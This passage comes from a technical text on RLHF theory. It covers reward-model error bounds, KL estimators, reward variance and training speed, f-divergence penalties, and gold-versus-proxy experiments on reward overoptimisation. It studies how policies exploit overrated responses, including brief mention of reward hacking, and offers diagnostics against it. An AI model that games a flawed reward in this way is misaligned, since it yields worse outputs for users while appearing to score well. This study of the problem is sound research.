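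The KL term is the learned value that training has failed to reach. The last two terms compare the overestimates of π_T and π̂. Their difference is usually negative when training stops early, because π_T gives overrated responses less often than π̂ does.

In the three-response example, with η = 4 and C overrated by 0.5, suppose training stops at the policy that would be optimal at η = 2. This policy gives A 45% of the time, B 41% and C 14%. It falls 0.011 short of the best learned value, but the reward model overestimates its value by 0.069, compared with 0.086 for the η = 4 optimum, so the gap is 0.039 instead of 0.046. If the reward model had scored C correctly, stopping at η = 2 would have produced a gap of 0.013, a quarter of the attainable improvement.

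### Limited samples and a clipped penalty

Training also works from samples. It draws n prompts and K responses to each, scores them with r̂, and estimates the KL divergence by averaging the log ratio ℓ = log(π/π₀) over the same responses. A few responses can have extreme log ratios, so many implementations clip ℓ to the range from −τ to τ. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the distance between the objective measured in this way and the policy's true regularised value. They insert two intermediate quantities, the learned value with a clipped penalty and unlimited samples, and the learned value with the exact penalty. The total error is then at most the sum of three parts:

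| Error | Bound | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | (1 + 2τ/η) · ( √(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK)) ) | More prompts, more responses, a smaller τ |
| Clipping | (1/η) · E_π[ max(\|ℓ\| − τ, 0) ] | A larger τ |
| Reward shift | √(1 + χ²) · √(E_train[Δ²]) | A more accurate reward model, or data closer to the policy's responses |

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for rewards between 0 and 1. Each response contributes r̂ − ℓ/η, which lies in an interval of length 1 + 2τ/η. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded independent numbers differs from its mean, gives one square-root term for the prompts and one for the responses. The prompt term does not depend on K. In the last row, χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the policy's prompts and responses from those in the reward model's training data.

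With 10,000 prompts like the one in the example, K = 4, η = 4, τ = 1 and δ = 5%, the two square roots are 0.0148 and 0.0074 and the multiplier is 1.5, so the sampling error is at most 0.033. No log ratio under π̂ exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the clipping error is zero. The root-mean-square reward error on the reference policy's responses is 0.158 and the coverage factor is 1.16, which gives 0.184 for the reward shift. The total bound is 0.217, while the actual error is 0.086. A developer who measures a value of 0.364 can conclude only that the true value is above 0.147, which does not establish an improvement on the reference policy's 0.27.

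Drawing 40 responses per prompt instead of 4 would lower the sampling bound from 0.033 to 0.026. Keeping 4 responses per prompt and quadrupling the number of prompts would lower it to 0.017, with fewer than half as many responses in total. Tang and colleagues conclude that one response per prompt is best if every response takes the same compute. If processing a new prompt takes c times as much compute as generating a response, the best number of responses per prompt is c^(2/3), or 4 when c is 8. This advice applies to measuring a value, but training needs several responses to the same prompt, or some other baseline, to tell which ones scored better than expected.

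The sampling bound is very loose near the optimum. The closed form implies that r̂ − ℓ/η is the same for every response to a prompt once training has reached π̂. In the example it is 0.364 for A, B and C, so a single response gives the exact value. The spread of r̂ − ℓ/η across responses to the same prompt, computed without clipping, is therefore a check on how far training still has to go, and it takes little compute.

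The table's bound also assumes that the policy was fixed before anyone drew the prompts. If a developer uses those prompts to pick the best of 20 checkpoints, the sampling term grows by about 36%. If the policy was trained on the prompts, the term includes a KL divergence between distributions over the network's parameters. For a model with billions of parameters, this divergence is likely to be far too large for the bound to be useful.

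In practice, overfitting to the prompts may matter little. In the experiments of *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, rewards on training and test prompts were nearly identical after six passes through the data. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, give a theoretical reason, assuming a known reward that is linear in fixed features and a set of policies that includes the best one. The same parameters are then best for every prompt, so training on a limited set of prompts does not favour the wrong parameters, although it may leave some undetermined.

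The bound on the gap has one part that falls like 1/√n and another that depends on the number of training steps T. The second part falls like T^(−1/4) with exact gradients and T^(−1/8) with sampled ones, so halving it takes 16 and 256 times as many steps, respectively. These are upper bounds, and real training may need far fewer steps.

### When the code applies a different penalty

A small τ reduces sampling noise but distorts the penalty. Tang and colleagues minimise the sum of the two bounds and find that the best τ clips a fraction of responses equal to twice the sum of the two square roots. This fraction is 4.4% in the numerical case and 14% with 1,000 prompts.

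The rule treats the policy as given, but clipping also changes which policy training produces. If the code subtracts the clipped penalty from the reward, the penalty can change the difference between two responses' scores by at most 2τ/η. When their learned rewards differ by more than that, training drives the probability of the lower-scored response to zero. With τ = 0.5 and η = 4 the limit is 0.25, and B's learned reward is 0.3 higher than A's, so the probability of A falls to zero, whereas the exact penalty would keep it at 31%. Setting τ = η avoids this for rewards between 0 and 1, because no log ratio at the exact optimum is larger than η.

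Even without clipping, the code may not apply the penalty its author intended. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two estimators of the KL divergence. K1 is the plain log ratio, and K3 adds a correction that averages to zero and reduces the noise. Code can subtract either estimator from the reward, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. When training uses fresh responses from the current policy, only one of these four combinations gives the correct gradient on average.

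| Estimator and place | Effect on the gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct KL penalty | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No penalty on average, only noise | Unstable in some runs |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Collapsed, partly or completely |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL for each token | Stable |

Using K1 in the loss amounts to training with an infinite η. Using K3 in the loss, the usual choice in the widely used training algorithm GRPO, replaces reverse KL with a penalty that has a different sensitivity. The KL formulas for the overestimate and the gap do not describe a policy trained in either way.

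Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems and found that K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss for both models. A program checked the answers, so the differences did not come from a faulty reward model. With a penalty weight of 0.05 (η = 20), Qwen's average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama the improvements were 16% and 4%. All four combinations (K1 or K3, in the reward or the loss) are biased when training uses responses from an older version of the policy, as large asynchronous runs do.

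### Reward models that leave the objective flat

With the right penalty and plenty of samples, training can still be too slow to get near π̂. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that this happens when the reward model gives similar scores to all the responses that the initial policy is likely to produce. Let t be the training time (the learning rate times the number of steps, for very small steps) until the average reward on some prompt has risen by γ. For rewards between −1 and 1,

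t ≥ min{ 1 − e^(−γ/9), 1 − e^(−ηγ/3) } / (8L²G²) · ( E_x Var_π₀(r̂) )^(−1/3).

L is the maximum response length, and G is the largest factor by which a small change in the network's parameters can change its next-token scores during training. The variance is averaged over the training prompts. The bound applies to any reward, including the learned and true rewards, and contains no term for accuracy.

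Policy gradient methods raise the probability of responses that score above average, so if all the scores are nearly equal, the gradient is nearly zero. The proof of the theorem must also show that the gradient does not grow quickly once training is under way. It does not, because the higher derivatives of the objective also shrink with the variance of the scores.

The inequality describes how training time scales with the variance, but it is too weak to predict the length of a run. For γ = 0.1, responses of up to 512 tokens, G = 1 and a variance of 0.1, the minimum time is about a hundredth of one step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Reducing the variance a thousandfold raises the minimum time only tenfold.

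Two further theorems assume that each response has its own parameter. The first compares two reward models. One ranks every pair of responses correctly but squeezes all its scores into a tiny range, and the other ranks nearly every pair wrongly but gives one good response the top score. Training on the accurate model can take arbitrarily long. With a weak enough penalty, training on the inaccurate one takes time of order 1/p, where p is the good response's initial probability. The second theorem shows that training on the same reward model can be fast from one initial policy and slow from another, because the variance depends on which responses the policy produces.

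"Perfectly accurate" here refers only to the ranking. A model with squeezed scores has large reward errors in the sense of Δ, and these make the policy worse even if training reaches the optimum. If the reward model in the example divided every true reward by 10, its ranking would be perfect, but the optimal policy for that model at η = 4 would lose 81% of the attainable improvement, nearly as much as when C is overrated by 0.5.

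Multiplying the scores by 10 would correct the optimum but may not fix training. When the variance is low, noise can dominate a gradient estimated from samples, and scaling the rewards amplifies the noise along with the signal. In the researchers' preliminary experiments, scaling did not change the results.

### Accuracy and reward variance in experiments

In the main experiment, the researchers trained the language model Pythia-2.8B, using ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons between the initial policy's own responses and comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They built a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores while keeping its ranking, and put all the rewards on the same scale.

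| Reward used for training | Variance under the initial policy | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

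Training on the compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model even raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself did. After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a reward model's variance, −0.40 with its accuracy (averaged over the two kinds of response), and 0.94 with the average of accuracy and variance.

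These correlations rest on six reward models. Among the five trained ones, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rise together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Only the compressed model, which the researchers designed to have low variance, separates them clearly. The finding also comes from short training runs. With longer training on a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained on accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence, which is an advantage when policies are judged by regularised value.

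The researchers repeated the comparison with other policies of up to 3 billion parameters and public reward models of up to 8 billion. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, the reward model with the highest variance did not raise the true reward most.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, also found that a higher score on RewardBench did not always lead to a better policy, but explains this differently, treating susceptibility to reward hacking as the more decisive factor. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model made responses longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable and gave better results.

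### Flat in the parameters, flat in the reward

In these theorems, flatness refers to the objective as a function of the network's parameters, and it determines how quickly training progresses. The earlier formulas use the curvature of the best attainable value as a function of the reward, which determines how far the optimum moves when the reward changes.

The sensitivity of the optimal policy to reward errors and the initial speed of training can each be small when the other is not. The gradient of the penalty is zero at the reference policy, so the initial speed of training does not depend on η, whereas the sensitivity is proportional to η when η is small. At η = 0.1 the optimal policy in the example hardly reacts to reward errors, but training starts as fast as it does at η = 4. When the reference policy gives B only 1% of the time and η = 20, the optimal policy gives B 82% of the time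 and depends strongly on B's score. Training starts slowly in this case because the variance of the true reward under the reference policy is only 0.005, compared with 0.026 in the usual example.

The two coincide in the linear setting of Li and colleagues, where the policy's parameters θ are also the weights of a reward function. If V is the covariance of the features over the policy's responses, the gradient is ηV(θ\* − θ), and the gap is about (η/2)(θ\* − θ)ᵀV(θ\* − θ) near the optimum. In a direction where V is small, an error in the weights adds little to the gap, but training also corrects it slowly. V can be small at the current policy and large at the optimum, as when B is rare, so a gradient close to zero doesn't show that training has finished. Natural policy gradient removes V from the speed of training without changing the optimum, but it requires inverting a matrix with one row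 per network parameter, which is impractical for language models.

A weak response to the reward therefore limits the harm from reward errors in two ways. Low sensitivity limits it permanently, because even the optimal policy barely reacts to an error. A flat objective only delays it, and the error will eventually affect the policy if training continues. Both also limit what the policy learns from correct scores.

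Raising the reward variance speeds up training but does not make it safer, because errors add to the variance. Overrating C by 1 raises the variance under the reference policy from 0.026 to 0.062 and leads training towards a policy with a gap of 0.38. The same caution applies to methods that select training prompts by how much their responses' scores vary. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) notes that earlier versions of these methods assumed rewards that a program can verify, and extends them to instructions where the reward is a graded judgement.

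A developer using a learned reward can compare the standard deviation of scores across responses to a prompt with the standard error of those scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.25 and are independent of the true rewards, about 70% of the variance in the scores used for training is error.

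## Testing which source of uncertainty dominates

To find out why a policy falls short, a developer can compare its measured suboptimality gap with the predicted gap, (η/2) · T̄ · Var_π′(Δ). Computing either gap requires the true reward, which nobody knows for real preferences. Researchers therefore either simulate small problems and choose the true reward themselves, or use a strong reward model in place of the annotators.

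### Four samplers in a simulated problem

Wu and colleagues used simulations to test the two learning methods in their 2026 paper. Each prompt x and each response a is a list of five numbers, and the reward is xᵀWa, where W is a 5 × 5 matrix, so the learner estimates 25 parameters. The entries of W, the ten fixed responses and each new prompt are random numbers between 0 and 1. In each round, a simulated annotator compares two responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the learner refits W, and a numerical solver computes the optimal policy. The solver leaves no training error, so any gap comes from the reward error and the penalty.

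The simulation compares four ways of choosing the pairs: uniformly at random, greedily from the current policy, optimistically with a bonus multiplier of 0.1, and from the sensitivity distribution π′ with its two variants. Wu and colleagues ran the simulation under the chi-squared mixture and under the sum of reverse and forward KL. They report that both of their methods converge well, that sampling from π′ does better than optimistic sampling, and that greedy sampling is competitive. They plot the gaps as curves averaged over five runs and describe them only as a ranking. They do not give η or the number of rounds in their description of the set-up.

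In theory, the gap after many rounds should behave roughly like a chi-squared variable with 25 degrees of freedom, whose standard deviation is 28% of its mean. With five runs each, two samplers' gaps would then have to differ by about 40% for a standard test to tell them apart.

The optimistic method also adds very little optimism. Its bonus is 0.1 times the length of a response's feature difference, measured with the inverse data covariance. Each comparison has a weight of at most 0.25, so the standard error of the reward is at least twice that length, and the bonus is at most a twentieth of a standard error. The experiment therefore compares two nearly greedy methods and provides little evidence about optimism with the much larger bonus that the theorem requires.

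The theory also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, but xᵀWa is a sum of 25 products that average one eighth each, so a typical reward is about 3 unless the code rescales it.

### Better sampling does not measure sensitivity

The choice of pairs can change only the reward error, because T̄ and π′ at the optimum depend only on the true reward, η and f. The π′ sampler reduces this error where sensitivity is high, so its lead shows that the location of the errors matters, not that sensitivity causes much of the error.

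The predicted gap is also a product, so a single run's gap has no share due to sensitivity, as a sum would. A developer can instead compare two runs. If one has twice the gap of the other, the developer can ask how much of that factor of two comes from η · T̄ and how much from the variance of the error.

Even the lead of π′ has several possible causes, because the method also pairs π⁺ with π⁻ and reweights the loss. T-PILAF, the KL version of the sampler, would separate these effects, since it uses the same pairs and weights with the policy in place of π′, but it is not among the four samplers. One result does favour the sensitivity explanation. Sampling from π′ did best both under the chi-squared mixture, where π′ lies closer to the reference policy than the trained policy does, and under the sum of the two KL divergences, where it lies further away. Broader sampling alone therefore cannot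 explain the lead.

### Gaps under different penalties have different scales

Wu and colleagues also plot the gaps for different f together and find smaller gaps for the mixture and for the sum of the KL divergences than for plain KL. They interpret this as consistent with their smaller constants for those penalties.

However, each f defines its own objective and its own best policy. Near the reference policy, the gap and the attainable improvement are both proportional to η/f″(1), where f″(1) is 1 for KL, 2 for the sum and 3 for the mixture. At equal η, the same reward error therefore gives gaps in the ratio 1 : 1/2 : 1/3. One would expect the plotted ranking if the reward were learned equally well under every penalty, so the ranking gives no reason to prefer one of them.

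Dividing each gap by the attainable improvement removes most of this effect. Comparing true reward at the same divergence from the reference policy is even more useful, because the comparison does not depend on the scale of any penalty.

In the three-response example with C overrated by 1, the mixture at η = 12.7 has a true reward of 0.245, against 0.153 for KL at η = 4. But the faulty reward pushes the KL policy further from the reference policy, to a divergence of 0.84 instead of the mixture's 0.49. At η = 3.09, the KL policy also has a divergence of 0.49, and its true reward is 0.196. About half of the mixture's advantage therefore comes from staying closer to the reference, and the other half comes from protection against the reward error. Both policies are still worse than the reference, which has a true reward of 0.27.

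When two policies are compared at the same KL divergence, the KL penalty always gives the higher learned reward, because its optimal policy maximises learned reward at that divergence. Here it gives 0.662, against 0.650 for the other penalty. If another penalty gives more true reward at the same KL divergence, the reason must be error in the learned reward.

### How the gap falls with fixed data

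In their 2025 analysis of f-divergences, Zhao and colleagues simulated learning from numerical ratings collected in advance. Their simplest problems have two responses and come from their lower-bound proofs. Averaged over 100 trials, the gap falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of ratings, under both the KL and chi-squared penalties. The gap is larger under KL when the reference policy covers the good response poorly, but it does not vary with coverage under chi-squared.

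A short calculation explains the contrast. Suppose the reward model keeps a separate average rating for each of K responses, and each rating has variance s². The error on response a then has variance s²/(nπ₀(a)). The penalty f(u) = α(u − 1)²/2 weights that error by π₀(a)/α, so the reference probability cancels. The expected gap is

η (K − 1) s² / (2αn),

whatever the reference policy, provided that no response's probability falls to zero. Under KL the weight is π\*(a), and (K − 1)/α gives way to the same sum as for comparisons, Σ_a π\*(a)(1 − π\*(a)) / π₀(a). In the three-response example the sum is 1.4. It rises to 15 if the reference policy gives B only 1% of the time and η is 20. Under chi-squared the corresponding factor is 2/α in both cases. The formula also accounts for another of the simulations, in which Zhao and colleagues set α = 2¹⁵/n and found that the gap stayed level as n grew.

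A larger simulation has 100 responses, each with 20 random features, and a linear reward. In one version the reference policy is uniform. In the other two, it puts 90% of its probability on the 4 worst responses or 95% on the 20 worst, and spreads the rest evenly, which makes the best response 10 or 20 times as rare as under the uniform policy. The KL gaps for the three versions stay a steady distance apart as the sample size n grows, while the chi-squared gaps nearly coincide once n is large.

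Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digit images, with the ten digits as responses. One reference policy was uniform and the other gave the digit 0 an extra half of the probability. Under KL, the two gaps differed considerably at first and then converged. This fits the theory less well, because a coverage coefficient that multiplies the required sample size should keep the curves a constant ratio apart.

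These experiments do not isolate the effect of coverage. The reference policy both supplies the data and anchors the penalty, so changing it also alters the best policy and the attainable improvement. The algorithms differ too, in that only the KL method is pessimistic, so some of its dependence on coverage may come from that pessimism. A cleaner test would keep the anchor and the algorithm fixed and change only the policy that supplied the ratings.

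### A strong reward model in place of annotators

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced a design that can show how large a real reward model's errors are, which simulations of this size cannot. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" reward, used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored its responses with the gold model. Because the gold model can score any text, Δ is known for every response, including those that only the optimised policy produces.

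The gold reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d = √KL, the gold reward followed d(a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning, where a and b are fitted constants, so it peaked at d = exp(a/b − 1). The formula d(a − b · d) fitted best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons and the KL penalty separately. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no more gold reward than one, but four times as many comparisons gave substantially more, so the number of labels was the constraint. When they varied the KL penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty acted like early stopping. At a given divergence, the penalty raised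 the proxy score but not the gold score, which is consistent with the property of KL described above. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

Gao and colleagues always labelled the response with the higher gold reward as the preferred one. Such labels do not determine the scale of the proxy's scores, because larger score differences always fit them better. The team therefore had to rescale the scores afterwards. A test of the predicted gap needs Δ and η in the same units, so it is better to sample each label with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula.

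The gold model should also be much larger than the proxy, or at least different from it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which uses this design, assumes that the reward model generally cannot represent the annotators' true reward. If the proxy could imitate the gold model perfectly, the true reward would be realisable and this assumption would not hold in the experiment.

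The design cannot reveal errors that the gold model shares with the proxy. Gao and colleagues cite the correlation between reward models as a reason their results may not carry over to people. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) checks for part of this problem by using two gold models built on different model families. The two have a correlation of 0.925 on reference responses, and the one built on Qwen favours Qwen's responses by about 0.05 standard deviations. The study's main results have the same direction under each gold model, under their average and under a separate language-model judge. Agreement among models is still weaker evidence than a sample of human judgements on the optimised policy's responses.

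### Recent sweeps of data and penalty

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) make the most complete recent use of the design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and, for each proxy, the strength of optimisation. They drew 8,192 responses from the reference policy for each of 128 prompts and weighted each response in proportion to exp(η r̂). This applies the closed form to a sample, without training a policy.

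The highest gold reward a proxy could deliver grew like √(log M). Their theoretical bound has the same form. If true rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation s, no policy can gain more than s · √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where K is its KL divergence from the reference and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a prompt. With p = 1, raising M from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the data-dependent limit by only 37%.

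This growth isn't directly comparable to the 1/n rate for the gap, which looks much faster. At a fixed penalty the best policy is fixed, and the gap to it can shrink like 1/n. Aouad and colleagues let the policy move further as the data improve, and the reward gained from moving further grows only like the square root of the divergence.

The data do not establish the exact formula. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, √(log M) explains 99.2% of the variation and log M explains 99.0%. A paired test cannot distinguish the two for this proxy, but it can for the 4-billion-parameter proxy. Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so M grew only because prompts were added, from 2 to 1,000. The experiment therefore measures the value of labelling more prompts. Testing the value of labelling more pairs on the same prompts would require varying the number of pairs per prompt separately.

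Other recent studies vary the penalty without a gold model. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares its training method with a standard one at several penalty weights and plots reward against KL divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) estimates the highest reward attainable at each divergence for η from 0.1 to 100. It uses the same reweighting with 10,000 responses per prompt, though fewer than 1,000 were usually enough. Policies trained with the standard algorithms PPO and GRPO stayed far below this limit on both a summarisation and a safety task, while best-of-n sampling came close to it. Because the policies were evaluated with the same learned reward they were trained on, the shortfall comes from training rather than from errors in the reward.

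### A procedure for separating the sources

Gold labels and reweighting together allow a developer to vary each source while holding the others still:

1. Train several proxies on different numbers of comparisons sampled from the gold reward.
2. Draw a few thousand responses per prompt from the reference policy and score them with the gold model and every proxy.
3. For each proxy, η and f, compute the optimal policy's weights on this pool under the proxy and under the gold reward. For penalties other than KL, the weights are h(η(r − λ)), with λ solved on the pool.
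4. Record the measured gap, the predicted gap, the share of the attainable improvement lost, the true reward and the KL divergence.
5. Train a real policy at one or two of the settings, and score fresh responses from it with the gold model.

Only the proxies and the last step require training, so testing the whole grid of penalties takes little compute. However, reweighting a pool of S responses cannot produce a KL divergence above log S, which is 9.0 for 8,192 responses. The PILAF experiments ended at divergences between 12 and 35, and even 12 would need more than 160,000 responses per prompt. A pool of 8,192 also has a 44% chance of missing a response that the reference policy gives once in 10,000 answers. The last step is therefore necessary even when the developer isn't interested in training errors.

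The table shows the penalty sweep for two versions of the three-response example under KL. In the first, C has its usual reference probability of 10% and the model overrates it by 0.5. In the second, the reference policy gives C 0.01% of the time and B 39.99%, and the model overrates C by 3. The predicted gap uses the variance under π\*.

| Error | η | Predicted gap | Measured gap | Share of improvement lost | True reward of trained policy |
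|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common response | 1 | 0.0087 | 0.0115 | 87% | 0.283 |
| | 2 | 0.0130 | 0.0232 | 87% | 0.296 |
| | 4 | 0.0133 | 0.0458 | 85% | 0.321 |
| Rare response | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0030 | 27% | 0.342 |
| | 2 | 0.0005 | 0.050 | 225% | 0.357 |
| | 4 | 0.0004 | 1.98 | 45 times | 0.085 |

When the error is on a common response, the gap and the attainable improvement both quadruple between η = 1 and η = 4, so the share lost barely changes. The larger gap therefore does not mean the policy is proportionally more sensitive to the error. A stronger penalty would only reduce the attainable improvement, and about the same share would be lost.

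When the error is on a rare response, the true reward rises until about η = 2 and then collapses. Gao and colleagues observed the same rise and fall. They show that an independent, normally distributed error cannot produce it, since the true reward would keep rising with the proxy score, and they attribute most of the fall to responses unlike the proxy's training data. At η = 2 the trained policy still has a higher true reward than the reference policy's 0.32, but its regularised value is already lower, because it gives C 200 times as often as the reference policy does and incurs a large penalty.

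If the ratio of measured to predicted gap is near 1, the errors are small enough for the formula to apply, and the developer can then tell whether η · T̄ or the variance changed between two settings. In the rare case, the ratio is above 100 at η = 2, and only the exact gap is reliable.

A second ratio indicates where the error lies. It is the variance of Δ under the trained policy's sensitivity distribution divided by its variance under the reference policy. At η = 4 it is 1.6 for the common response and about 1,650 for the rare one, C. A reasonable number of additional comparisons between reference responses would fix the error for the common response. However, only one in 5,000 of those pairs would contain C, whereas a third of the pairs drawn from the trained policy compare C with a different response.

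### Which remedy each outcome points to

| Outcome | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gap halves when the comparisons double, and the share lost hardly depends on η | Too few labels on ordinary responses | More data from the same source |
| The gap levels off with more data, and Δ varies far more under π′ than under π₀ | Errors on responses the data rarely contain | Comparisons of the optimised policy's responses |
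| The gap stays level even after those comparisons | A reward the model cannot represent | A larger or different reward model |
| The true reward peaks and then falls as η grows | High sensitivity to a few overrated responses | A stronger penalty, or an f that limits rare responses |
| The reweighted policy has a small gap but the trained one has a large gap | Training stopped short of the optimum | Longer training or a better algorithm |

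Longer training is worth trying only after the reweighted policy π̂ has passed its own test. If π̂ already has a large gap, training that gets closer to it will usually make the overestimate worse. More steps may not help even when the reward is good. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured a shortfall that remained after a wide search over training settings.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same reward, because training also changes the policy in ways unrelated to the reward. It is therefore better to compare training algorithms by plotting gold reward against proxy reward. KL divergence is still a fair measure for comparing two penalties whose exact optima the developer has computed.

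Several outcomes can appear together, and the easiest remedy is then often temporary. With the rare error, lowering η from 4 to 2 raises the true reward from 0.085 to 0.357 without new labels. Correcting C's score and returning to η = 4 would raise it to 0.407.
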